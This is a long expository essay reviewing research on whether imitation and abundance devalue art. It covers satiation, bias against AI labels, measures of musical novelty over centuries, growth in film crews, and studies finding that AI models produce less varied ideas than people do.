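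Hoel and Alexander largely agree that abundance can make people enjoy the original less. They disagree more about whether the loss is permanent, and Alexander gives more weight to what people gain from abundance.

Whether the craze did more good than harm can depend on how long the loss lasts. Suppose a million fans each watch a Ghibli film once a year and get $10 of enjoyment beyond what they pay, and imitations reduce this to $8. The fans lose $2 million a year. If 50 million people each had 10 cents' worth of fun making a picture, their one-time gain was $5 million. The fans' loss would outweigh that gain if it lasted more than two and a half years. Sales might not reveal the loss, just as people in the imaginary town kept buying an album they had grown tired of.

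Ströberg, Andersen and Wiens (2017), in *Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation*, define semantic satiation as a temporary loss of meaning. In the laboratory, they showed 25 Swedish speakers a word such as "witch" 3 or 30 times, over at most 24 seconds, followed by a related word ("magic") or an unrelated one ("umbrella"). The brain normally responds differently to a word that doesn't fit its context. This difference was smaller after 30 repetitions than after 3, as if "witch" had lost some of its meaning.

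The effect doesn't happen to everyone. Moulin, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The the the the induction of jamais vu in the laboratory*, asked people to copy a word until it felt peculiar, but only about two-thirds reported the feeling.

Hoel's argument also requires satiation to occur when the copies aren't identical, and the evidence for this is mixed. Ströberg and colleagues changed the capitals and type style at each repetition and still found satiation. But they describe an earlier experiment in which it occurred when listeners heard one voice repeating a word and not when they heard several. "WITCH" and "witch" are also much more alike than a family portrait and *Totoro*.

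Satiation can spread from a word to something related to it. People normally process a face more easily the second time they see it. According to the review *The role of language in emotion*, this advantage shrank when people had said a word like "anger" aloud 30 times before first seeing a scowling face. But the spread seems limited. In another experiment that Ströberg and colleagues describe, repeating a word 22 times interfered with judgments about related words but not unrelated ones. This gives little support to Hoel's fear that too much Ghibli would drain the meaning from art as a whole.

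### How alike the copies are, and who sees them

Repetition can also increase enjoyment. Since the psychologist Robert Zajonc's experiments in the 1960s, researchers have often found that people like an unfamiliar word, face or picture more after seeing it several times. Liking tends to level off after many more exposures and may then fall, which fits the habituation behind Martindale's theory of art. Imitations could therefore help or harm an original, depending on how familiar it already is and how much they resemble it.

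A simple formula with invented numbers shows how. Let E be a person's total exposure, counting each viewing of the original as 1 and each imitation as a fraction s, which is larger for closer copies. Suppose that familiarity changes the person's liking for the original by

E − E²/40

This rises until E reaches 20, then falls back to zero at 40. The table shows a fan who has seen a film ten times and then sees 100 imitations.

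| How much each imitation counts (s) | Total exposure (E) | Change in liking due to familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 0 |

Loose imitations make this fan like the film more, while close ones remove all the liking that familiarity had added. Someone who had never seen the film would come to like it more even after fairly close imitations, since 100 of them at s = 0.25 raise E only to 25. Someone who saw no imitations would be unaffected.

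Hoel's argument differs from the argument that a field can be exhausted. When a songwriter finds a good melody, one fewer remains to be found, and copying it doesn't reduce the number further. In Hoel's argument, the copies do the damage, and only to people who come across them. Karnofsky also cares about resemblance, but in his account the new work suffers because it resembles the old one.

How closely machines can imitate originals depends on the art form. An AI trained on an author's work can imitate the author's style well enough that even expert readers prefer its prose, according to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). The training cost about $81 on average, compared with roughly $25,000 to pay a professional for the same amount of writing.

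Visual artists were less impressed. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), contemporary artists graded ChatGPT's imitations of their own work. The grades averaged 3.58 for recognizable style, which the researchers call very low, and 4.83 for aesthetic value. Ion Grigorescu complained that ChatGPT had missed the idea behind a painting he had meant to leave visually incomplete. Grades varied widely between artists, both in this study and in *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), in which artists judged pictures by Google's Gemini. Philip Patkowitsch, one of the artists in the second study, thought Gemini's imitations presented his works better than ChatGPT's had, but only because they reused parts of the original image. Artists probably notice differences that most viewers would miss, so these grades may understate how much the copies look like the originals to the public.

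However, if imitations do harm by making originals seem less rare, it matters less how close the resemblance is or how many imitations people see. Just hearing that a machine could now draw a scene in 30 seconds might make a fan value a hand-drawn one less.

### What an AI label does

Many experiments have tested how people judge a work when they believe a machine made it. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, showed 316 Americans an AI-made picture and told about half of them that it was by a human artist. Those people rated their appreciation of it at 4.93 out of 7 on average, while those who knew AI had made it rated theirs at 4.32. The gap is 0.47 standard deviations, a medium effect.

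*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, found the same bias in how people rate creative writing, across 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the effect, according to the Ross School of Business' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*.

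De Rooij (2025) found in a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, that labelling pictures as AI-made had a moderate effect on how much meaning people saw in them and a small effect on how people felt about them. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the effects were much weaker among younger people, so the bias may not last. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the studies presented AI as an artist working alone, which is not how artists typically use it.

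People may also not act on the preferences they state. Researchers wrote in Stuff (2025) that most of the more than 650 people in their study said they preferred stories by humans, yet participants spent as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-written.

Outside the laboratory, pictures often have no label. In 2024 Alexander asked readers of his blog to say which of 50 pictures were human-made and to name a favorite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed the answers of 9,152 people and found that those who chose a picture as their favorite were 22.1 percentage points more likely than others to judge it human-made. Of the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favorite. Disliking AI therefore does little to protect originals from imitations that people mistake for human work.

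### Testing Hoel's prediction

All these experiments measure how people judge the machine's work, while Hoel's claim is about the original. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) comes closer to testing that claim. Across three experiments, about 1,900 participants rated two paintings in turn, the second always labeled as human-made. They rated the second painting more highly when the first was labeled as AI-made than when it was also labeled as human-made. One of Hoel's readers reported a similar change, saying that making many AI pictures had taught him what was missing and increased his respect for real artists.

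This result is the opposite of what Hoel predicted, but the study didn't test his prediction directly. The researchers excluded anyone who knew either painting. Participants saw one AI-labeled picture instead of hundreds, and it wasn't an imitation of the other painting. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how people respond to a work they already love after seeing many imitations of it.

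Such an experiment could recruit people who love *Totoro*, have them rate a clip from it, and divide them at random into four groups. For two weeks, one group would see 20 AI pictures a day in Ghibli's style, another would see AI pictures in unrelated styles, a third would see real frames from Ghibli films, and the last would see no pictures. Everyone would rate another clip the day after the two weeks ended and again three months later.

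If Hoel is right, enjoyment should fall most among those who saw the imitations and still be lower after three months. If it fell just as much among those who saw real frames, the cause would be repetition, and imitations would be no worse than the real thing. Telling some people that fans had drawn the imitations by hand would show whether it matters that a machine made them. Varying how closely the pictures matched Ghibli's style would test whether imitations that are only "close enough" still reduce enjoyment.

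Half of each group could also receive a guide to what to look for in the clip, to test Alexander's advice about attention. The guide may help, because in *Where does the bias begin?*, cues to the meaning of artworks raised people's interest in them from 4.51 to 5.06, while an AI label lowered it from 4.90 to 4.67.

The experiment would need about 65 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which is about the size of the AI label's effect. It would need about 400 per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation.

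## Has novelty in music and art fallen as works piled up?

If artists are using up the good possibilities in a field, new works should resemble earlier ones more and more as works accumulate. Karnofsky looked for exhaustion in counts of famous people, which depend on critics' taste. Researchers can also examine the works themselves, using computers to compare thousands of digitized pieces of music note by note.

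### Scoring a melody

One common way to measure novelty is to ask how often earlier pieces made the same moves as the new one. Park, Nam and Park (2019), in *Quantifying Novelty and Influence, and the Patterns of Paradigm Shifts*, did this for piano music. A toy example with three notes shows how their score works. Suppose that all earlier melodies together contain 21 moves from one note to the next:

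| | To C | To D | To E |
|---|---|---|---|
| From C | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| From D | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| From E | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Nobody has yet played the same note twice in a row. Park and colleagues add 1 to every count so that untried moves have a probability above zero. The moves from C to C, D and E then have counts of 1, 6 and 3, which add up to 10, so their probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The other two rows contain the same numbers in a different order.

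A melody's novelty is the average, over its moves, of the logarithm of 1 divided by the move's probability:

novelty = (1/m) × [log₁₀(1/p₁) + … + log₁₀(1/pₘ)]

Here m is the number of moves and p₁ to pₘ are their probabilities. (The full version also scores the opening chord.) Three short melodies get very different scores:

| Melody | Probabilities of its moves | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| C D E C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.22 |
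| C E D C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.52 |
| C C D D | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.74 |

Once the third melody joins the archive, an exact copy of it scores only 0.58. If composers continued until all nine moves were equally common, every melody would score 0.48 and none could stand out, which is roughly what an exhausted field would look like.

The score also depends on the size of the archive. A move that has never been used scores 1 here, but it would score 2.8 if the archive were 100 times as large with the same proportions. Scores from different periods are therefore only roughly comparable.

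### Four centuries of classical music

Park and colleagues scored the novelty of 900 piano works by 19 composers, from Bach and Handel to Ravel, treating each piece as a sequence of chords. Novelty was lowest in the Classical period, from about 1750 to 1820, when Haydn and Mozart were writing, and then rose again. The average was 4.40 for Classical works and 4.78 for the Romantic works of the following century. The scores are logarithms, so a typical chord change in a Romantic piece was about 2.4 times less probable than one in a Classical piece, even though Romantic composers had the most earlier music to differ from. Baroque works also averaged 4.78, but Park and colleagues have little confidence in that figure because they had few earlier works to compare them with.

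The number of different chord changes composers had ever used also kept growing, fastest in the Romantic period. This running total can't fall, so growth alone proves little, but it would have leveled off if composers had been close to using up a fixed stock.

Park and colleagues also measured a composer's influence by how much less probable a later piece would be without that composer's works. If one composer had written all five moves from C to D in the toy archive, removing her works would cut the probability of that move from 0.6 to 0.1. Her influence on it would be the base-10 logarithm of 6, or 0.78. By this measure, Beethoven became the leading influence of his time, although he ranked in the lower half of the 19 composers for novelty. Handel was less novel than Bach but had more influence on later composers. Low novelty is therefore weak evidence that music is getting worse.

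This method wrongly rates a piece as more novel if the composer moves it to an unusual key. González-Espinoza and Plotkin (2026) corrected for this in *Quantifying the evolution of harmony and novelty in western classical music*. They estimated the key of every bar, expressed it relative to the main key of the piece, and scored the moves from key to key in 3,483 pieces. Novelty again fell early in the Classical period, then climbed steeply and kept rising through the Romantic and Modern periods. Their software isn't very reliable on complicated music. Its key estimates matched those of experts for more than 80% of bars in Mozart's piano sonatas but only a little over 55% in Beethoven's string quartets.

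González-Espinoza and Plotkin attribute the dip in these scores to Classical composers' preference for clarity and their use of a shared stock of harmonic patterns. Mozart, among the least novel composers in their data, explored stranger harmony late in his career, and his successors went much further, so the low scores of the 1770s did not mean that harmony was running out.

Nakamura and Kaneko (2019), in *Statistical Evolutionary Laws in Music Styles*, found a steadier trend in 9,727 pieces by 76 composers. Tritones, intervals such as C to F sharp that music theorists long treated as dissonances to avoid, became more common between 1500 and 1900. So did moves that don't fit within a single major scale.

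Like the poets Martindale studied, composers may have turned to rarer combinations because the plainer ones were overused, but they kept finding new ones for four centuries.

Nakamura and Kaneko explain the trend with a model in which each generation of composers learns from existing works, and audiences favor pieces that differ from earlier ones but still fit the style. Rare events become more common when audiences care enough about novelty, but can become less common when audiences care more about typicality. In 761 songs from enka, a sentimental genre of Japanese popular music, unusual rhythms became rarer over time. Nakamura and Kaneko suggest that enka listeners prefer typical songs to novel ones. So a fall in novelty can reflect what an audience wants, much as Levenson said of Chinese painting.

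These three studies support one another less than they seem to, because they all took scores from the same website, Kunst der Fuge.

### Popular music since 1950

The best-known evidence of decline comes from Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*. They analyzed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010, sampling a million beats for each period so that the growing number of songs wouldn't affect the results. Over time, songs moved between chords by fewer and more conventional routes. Timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes a flute from a guitar, became more uniform because the most common sounds took a growing share. Recordings also got about 9 decibels louder.

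Serrà and colleagues concluded that an old tune could pass for a new one if someone simplified the chords a little, changed the instruments and turned up the volume. But they also found that each combination of notes led to only a few of the others. This leaves many "composition paths" undiscovered, although listeners might find some of them too hard to follow.

In the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, by contrast, musical diversity fell and then recovered. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, studied 17,094 songs, 86% of those that appeared in the chart between 1960 and 2010. They described each song as a mixture of 16 types of chord change and sound. Diversity fell to a low around 1986, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated, then rose to a peak in the early 2000s, so a study that stopped in 1986 would have reported only the decline.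 Mauch and colleagues also found bursts of rapid change around 1964, 1983 and 1991, the largest in 1991, when rap spread.

In *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, Parmer and Ahn (2019) measured complexity by how hard it is to predict what comes next in a song from what came just before. A melody that always cycles through C, D and E has no complexity in this sense. If each note leads equally often to either of two others, the complexity is 1 bit. In a collection of 905,896 songs, the complexity of timbre rose from 1960 until the 1990s, then leveled off. Among the 6,661 hits, it hardly changed. Parmer and Ahn also found that over 50 years, hits became more alike in loudness but not in pitch or rhythm.

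Melodies got simpler, at least in the biggest hits. For *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, Hamilton and Pearce (2024) transcribed 1,131 melodies from the top five songs of each year since 1950. Pitches and rhythms became more predictable, with sharp breaks in 1975 and 2000 and perhaps another in 1996. Notes also came faster, rising from 1.8 a second before 1975 to 2.8 after 2000. They stress that simpler doesn't mean worse, since listeners tend to prefer music of medium complexity.

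The broadest comparison is *Decoding the evolution of melodic and harmonic structure of Western music* (Di Marco, Loru and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 20,000 pieces in six genres over nearly four centuries. It treats each piece as a network of notes, linked when one follows another. Classical music and jazz were the most complex genres, but both became simpler and more like pop, rock, electronic music and hip hop, whose complexity stayed roughly the same.

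This result needs some caution because Di Marco and colleagues used the AI model Gemini to estimate when pieces from before 1980 came out, though they checked a sample of 100 by hand. Their main measure also gives lower scores to repetitive music, so playing a piece twice would roughly halve its score. Two other measures gave similar results, so this penalty is less likely to explain the trend.

### Why the results differ

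The sharpest conflict is between Serrà and colleagues, who found that timbre became more uniform, and Parmer and Ahn, who found that it became more complex. Both studies used the Million Song Dataset. Both can be right, because Serrà and colleagues measured diversity across songs, while Parmer and Ahn measured complexity within each song.

Suppose 100 bands all use the same four synthesizer sounds in an unpredictable order. Every song is complex, but the collection has little diversity. If each band instead played a whole song with one sound of its own, the songs would have no complexity, but the collection would be very diverse.

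The table also separates hits from everything else, because the charts have a fixed number of places and most of the growth in output never reaches them.

| Measure | All recordings | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of timbre across songs | Fell from 1965 (Serrà and colleagues) | Fell until about 1986, then recovered (Mauch and colleagues) |
| Complexity of timbre within a song | Rose until the 1990s (Parmer and Ahn) | Flat (Parmer and Ahn) |
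| Complexity of pitch within a song | Roughly steady (Parmer and Ahn) | Roughly steady (Parmer and Ahn), but melodies became simpler (Hamilton and Pearce) |

The findings in the last row conflict less than they seem to, because Parmer and Ahn counted all the pitches that sound together, including the accompaniment, while Hamilton and Pearce looked only at the melody.

None of these results is about novelty. Serrà and colleagues did find that the most common timbres of one period were often much less common in another, and they think this may hide the growing uniformity from listeners. *A computational study on outliers in world music* (Panteli, Benetos and Dixon, 2017) describes the closest thing to a novelty score for popular music, a study of 24,941 recordings from 1922 to 2010. In that study, the most influential songs were more innovative in the early 1970s and the mid-1990s than at other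 times, so innovation seems to have come in waves.

The dates of the turning points also differ. Hamilton and Pearce put their breaks in 1975 and 2000, which match none of the three bursts in the wider charts. They suggest that a new genre may spend years in the lower half of the Hot 100 before it reaches the top five. Melody may also change at different times from harmony and timbre.

### Styles that rise and fade

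Individual styles do seem to develop and then decline. *Instrumentational complexity of music genres and why simplicity sells* (Percino, Klimek and Thurner, 2014) used an online album database to see which instruments musicians played in each style. It measured a style's complexity by dividing the number of instruments in the style by the average number of styles that use those instruments. A style with 200 instruments, each used in 50 styles on average, scores 4.

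New wave and disco quickly became more complex in the 1970s, then simpler soon afterwards. Soul and funk also became simpler, folk barely changed, and indie rock gained complexity until the 1980s and kept it. Percino and colleagues found that styles that were becoming more complex attracted more albums, while styles that were becoming simpler had higher sales. They suggest that musicians experiment until they find a formula that sells, which others then repeat.

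That is plausible, but the correlations seem to come from only about 20 heavily recorded styles. The score can also fall when a style succeeds. If other musicians take up its instruments, so that each appears in 100 styles instead of 50, the score drops from 4 to 2 even though the style hasn't changed. Part of disco's apparent decline could come from other styles borrowing its instruments, as people who believe in the adjacent possible would expect.

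Painting has a much longer history than pop, so if any art shows a long decline, painting should. *Open-ended cumulative cultural evolution of Hollywood film crews* (Tinits and Sobchuk, 2020) describes a study by Sigaki, Perc and Ribeiro of almost 140,000 paintings from the past thousand years. The complexity of the images varied between artistic eras but didn't consistently rise or fall. Like the measures of complexity in songs, this can't show how much paintings differed from earlier ones, but it is evidence against the simple story that painters used up the elaborate possibilities and were left with plain ones, or the reverse.

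### Caution, copyright and comfort

Where variety did fall, a shortage of good ideas is only one possible cause. Record companies might be avoiding risks, copyright might make it legally dangerous to build on older songs, or musicians and listeners might be comfortable with the music they have.

If ideas were running out, obscure musicians should have as much trouble finding new ones as famous musicians do, but if companies were being cautious, the hits should change least. Parmer and Ahn found that timbre grew more complex in music as a whole but not in the charts. This fits caution better, though it would also fit an audience that prefers familiar sounds. However, Mauch and colleagues found no relentless decline in the musical diversity of the charts. That counts against the simplest version of the caution theory, in which some critics blame such a decline on control of the media by a few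 large companies.

Fear of a copyright lawsuit may stop a songwriter from reusing a good phrase, but it also gives her a reason to write something different. If that incentive were strong, hit melodies should have become more elaborate, because a simple tune is more likely to match one somebody already owns. Hamilton and Pearce found that they became simpler. This is weak evidence, since none of these studies measured the effect of copyright directly.

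The idea that comfort reduces novelty has some support from musicians. Percino and colleagues report that the French duo Daft Punk thought electronic music was in its "comfort zone and not moving one inch." The duo blamed computers that came with the same libraries of ready-made sounds. For their 2013 album *Random Access Memories*, they brought in 27 other musicians and chose from their riffs. Hamilton and Pearce suggest that loop-based software, which major studios adopted in the early 1990s, may have encouraged people to repeat melodic phrases. If these accounts are right, tools that made music easier to produce reduced its variety even though plenty of other possibilities remained.

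Hamilton and Pearce also mention the critic Mark Fisher, who thought the pace of modern life leaves people without the mental capacity to create or enjoy truly novel art. They regard his claim as untested.

Another possibility is that musicians moved their creative effort from melody to timbre. The music theorist David Temperley has argued that listeners can follow more complexity in one part of the music only if other parts stay simple. A fast melody, for example, may need small steps and plenty of repetition to be easy to sing. Hamilton and Pearce add that musicians in the 1950s were limited to the sounds of physical instruments, while anyone with a laptop can now make almost any sound. Pop melodies still use the same 12 notes. It would make sense for musicians to work less on tunes and more on timbre, as early farmers, in Dickerson's example, stopped domesticating new species and built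 cities.

### What the archives leave out

All these results depend on which works survived. Park and colleagues used pieces that pianists still play and study. If the forgotten composers of each period were more conventional, the scores overstate how novel ordinary music was, and the study could have missed a decline among them. The Million Song Dataset may have a different bias. Obscure recordings from the 1960s are less likely to have reached a digital archive than those from the 2000s, so some of the apparent growth in unusual sounds could come from better coverage of recent music.

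The archives are also mostly Western. Panteli and colleagues compared traditional music from around the world using two large collections. More than half of the 40,000 recordings from the Smithsonian came from the United States, and 17,000 of the 29,000 from the British Library came from the United Kingdom. They took at most 100 recordings from each country, which left 8,200 from 137 countries. Botswana's music was the most distinctive, and nothing like it appears in studies of the US charts.

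Diversity can fall between cultures while novelty rises within one of them. Panteli and colleagues mention a study of 901 recordings from Central Africa, which found Western influence in the scales of the recent ones. Someone who looked only at Western music would miss this kind of loss.

The choice of what to measure matters just as much. In González-Espinoza and Plotkin's data, the fourth least innovative composer is Scott Joplin, who wrote ragtime in the early 20th century. His harmony was conventional for its time, but ragtime's syncopated rhythm was new, and their metric doesn't measure rhythm. Park and colleagues make a similar point about the Classical period. Its greatest innovation in piano music may have been sonata form, which is a plan for a whole movement and can't be detected by a metric based on single chord changes. Di Marco and colleagues worked from MIDI files, which list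 the notes in a piece but not how they sound, so much of what is new in electronic music and hip hop would be missing.

These gaps make a fall in any one measure hard to interpret. Someone who knew only Joplin's harmony would see his low score as evidence of exhaustion.

### More people for each film

Before AI, music showed little sign of running out of possible combinations. Harmonic novelty rose for well over a century after its low point in the Classical period, and variety in the charts recovered after 1986. The clearest decline is in the complexity of hit melodies, which doesn't mean complex melodies had run out. But exhaustion can also mean that each good work takes more effort to find, and we can't tell from a recording or a score how long anyone worked on it.

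Film credits give some idea of effort. Tinits and Sobchuk took the 100 popular American films rated highest on the film site IMDb for each decade from 1910 to 2010, and counted everyone who worked on them except the actors. The average crew grew from 8 people in the 1910s to 604 in the 2000s. *Frankenstein* (1931) had a crew of 45, and *The Dark Knight* (2008) had 1,438.

Tinits and Sobchuk see this as progress. Film-makers kept useful jobs and added new ones, so the number of jobs in at least half of the films rose from 5 to 110. Once a job appeared in a tenth of the films, it had about a 91% chance of staying at least roughly as common in the next decade. New jobs also appeared faster as the existing ones multiplied, as the idea of the adjacent possible predicts. They estimate that doubling the variety of existing jobs led to about 83% more new ones, if crews were growing at the same rate.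 That is much slower than in Weitzman's model, where doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs, but it shows no sign of a limit.

Job titles are an imperfect measure of new ideas. For example, "additional assistant director" counts as an invention of the 1980s, but the new job probably didn't make that decade's films better.

The same figures fit Karnofsky's view that ideas get harder to find. A film now needs about 75 times as many people to be among the 100 best of its decade. Tinits and Sobchuk chose the same number of films from each decade, so their data can't show whether larger crews made better films. If *The Dark Knight* is much better than *Frankenstein*, the extra people may have been worth it. If the two are about equally good, making a film of that quality took 32 times as many people in 2008 as in 1931.

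Some of the growth surely has other causes. Studios compete to make films look spectacular, and film-makers can add almost unlimited work to each frame. A stage leaves less room for added work, and crews for Broadway musicals apparently stopped growing in the mid-20th century. A director could still remake *Frankenstein* with 45 people, but it would not be new to audiences.

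## Does machine output cover new ground?

The example of a field with 10 billion places assumed a machine that made a million different works a day. Real AI models often repeat themselves, so a million outputs may use up far fewer than a million possibilities.

### Why models repeat themselves

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking one, usually one of the most likely, so many requests lead to the same answer. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Of the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. At that rate, two people who ask separately will both get a river 72% of the time, and someone who wants a different metaphor will need about seven tries on average.

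Training on human preferences may further narrow the range of answers. Developers train models to give answers that people like, often using a second program, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The reward models' scores matched people's ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Some of that drop is inevitable, since near-ties are hard to rank. But if a reward model favors one of several equally good answers, training will push the language model toward that one. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the repetition comes from this kind of training.

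Finally, many people use the same few models. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique without AI, but with ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle." In another study they describe, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but the group's ideas became more alike, which a user who sees only their own results can't notice.

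### Measuring how alike ideas are

Most of this research relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. If each list is drawn as an arrow, the bottom adjusts for the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

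Suppose a book stand has the embedding (1, 0), a tablet stand (0.96, 0.28) and a water bottle (0, 1). The two stands have a similarity of 0.96, while the bottle has a similarity of 0 with the book stand and 0.28 with the tablet stand. These three similarities average 0.41, so the set's diversity, which is 1 minus the average, is 0.59. If a third stand, at (0.96, −0.28), replaced the bottle, diversity would fall to 0.08.

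Unlike the scores for melodies, this number measures diversity, not novelty.

### Better stories, less variety

In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group worked alone, another could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI help.

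Writers offered up to five AI-generated ideas produced stories that scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they seemed, than stories written without AI. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test, and they caught up with the others.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with up to five. These increases are larger than they look, because the similarity scores of stories by people working alone spanned only 8.1 points. Each rater read six stories, too few to notice that a plot was common across the whole group. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

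### Ideas for students

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports eight studies of ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. The studies began with 200 ideas from students and 200 from GPT-4. When the ideas were ranked by how likely people said they were to buy the product, GPT-4's were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top tenth. But the students' ideas had a diversity of 0.773, compared with 0.585 for GPT-4's when it saw no examples. Between 80% and 90% of that gap remained after an AI had rewritten all 400 ideas, so most of it came from the ideas themselves rather than their wording.

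Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalyzed data from three earlier studies and found that AI ideas were less diverse in all three. The difference ranged from small, for unusual uses for objects suggested by GPT-3, to very large, for some business ideas from GPT-4.

Low diversity was only partly a weakness. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median for both novelty and appeal. GPT-4 seems to have concentrated on commercially attractive ideas, and some of the variety it lacked was in products few people wanted.

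Newer models did better, though not consistently. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 0.756, and two models from early 2025 scored 0.752. OpenAI's o3-mini, also from early 2025, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organizers.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested three later models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models wrote short stories and smartphone slogans and suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, and Azad and Baten compared the results with people's answers to the same tasks. Their main measure is

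ρ = (1 − κ_AI) / (1 − κ_human)

where κ (kappa) is the average similarity between two answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If ρ is 1, the model's answers are as varied as people's. It was below 1 for every model on every task, and only 0.18 for GPT-5.4's slogans.

The results depend heavily on what counts as similar. Claude scored 0.31 on unusual uses when Azad and Baten compared embeddings, but 0.72 when they counted how often two answers named the same use. Gemini scored 0.94 by the second measure, close to human variety. Some of the sameness that embeddings detect must therefore come from something other than the basic idea, perhaps the wording.

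### How much sameness is normal?

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Models from different companies also gave similar answers, and two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

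For comparison, Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that two answers to the same question will always be fairly similar, because they share a subject. They found that in Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, which used a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, so the repetition is real but smaller than it first appeared.

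Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time from 25 models formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. They read answers from 43 of the models in the original study and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. This corrects the description but makes the answers look even more repetitive. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

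Neither study compared the models with people, who have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of those they received came from AI. The studies of product ideas, slogans and stories did include people, whose work was more varied than the models'.

### Lighthouses and cathedrals

Repetition can build up when one program's output becomes another's input. For *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a program that describes pictures. The generator drew a scene, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the generator drew that description. This continued for 100 rounds. The researchers started from 100 very different scenes and ran each at seven levels of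 randomness.

Hintze and colleagues had one program draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, then repeated the process with each new description. One run began with a prime minister studying documents before a military action. The picture turned into people reading in a library and finally into an empty, luxurious room decorated in red. Across the 700 runs, the same subjects kept appearing, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and cities at night. The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the results "visual elevator music." Other combinations of programs also ended in stock images. The choice of describing program affected how much the content changed from round to round far more than the choice of drawing program did.

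In *'Visual elevator music'*, the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal (2026) points out that neither program learned anything during the runs, so AI can produce sameness without training on its own output. He concludes that cultural stagnation is already happening. The experiment can't show that, because nobody chose or changed anything during the 100 rounds. A 50-word description also loses most of a picture's details no matter who writes it, as Elgammal acknowledges. Hintze and colleagues note that stories passed from person to person drift toward what the tellers already expect. The figure of 12 is also uncertain, because the sorting method puts every result into some group, and one group included both food and domestic scenes.

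### Getting the variety back

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produce more varied product ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, writing for randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
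| GPT-4o, drafting ideas and then making them more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the request | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, making existing ideas bolder twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, giving one idea in each separate session | 0.452 |

One persona was a nursing student who works night shifts, and one constraint was that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope. Mixing ideas from four companies' models worked slightly better than any of these methods, with a diversity of 0.763. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because GPT-4o kept making similar changes, such as adding scents.

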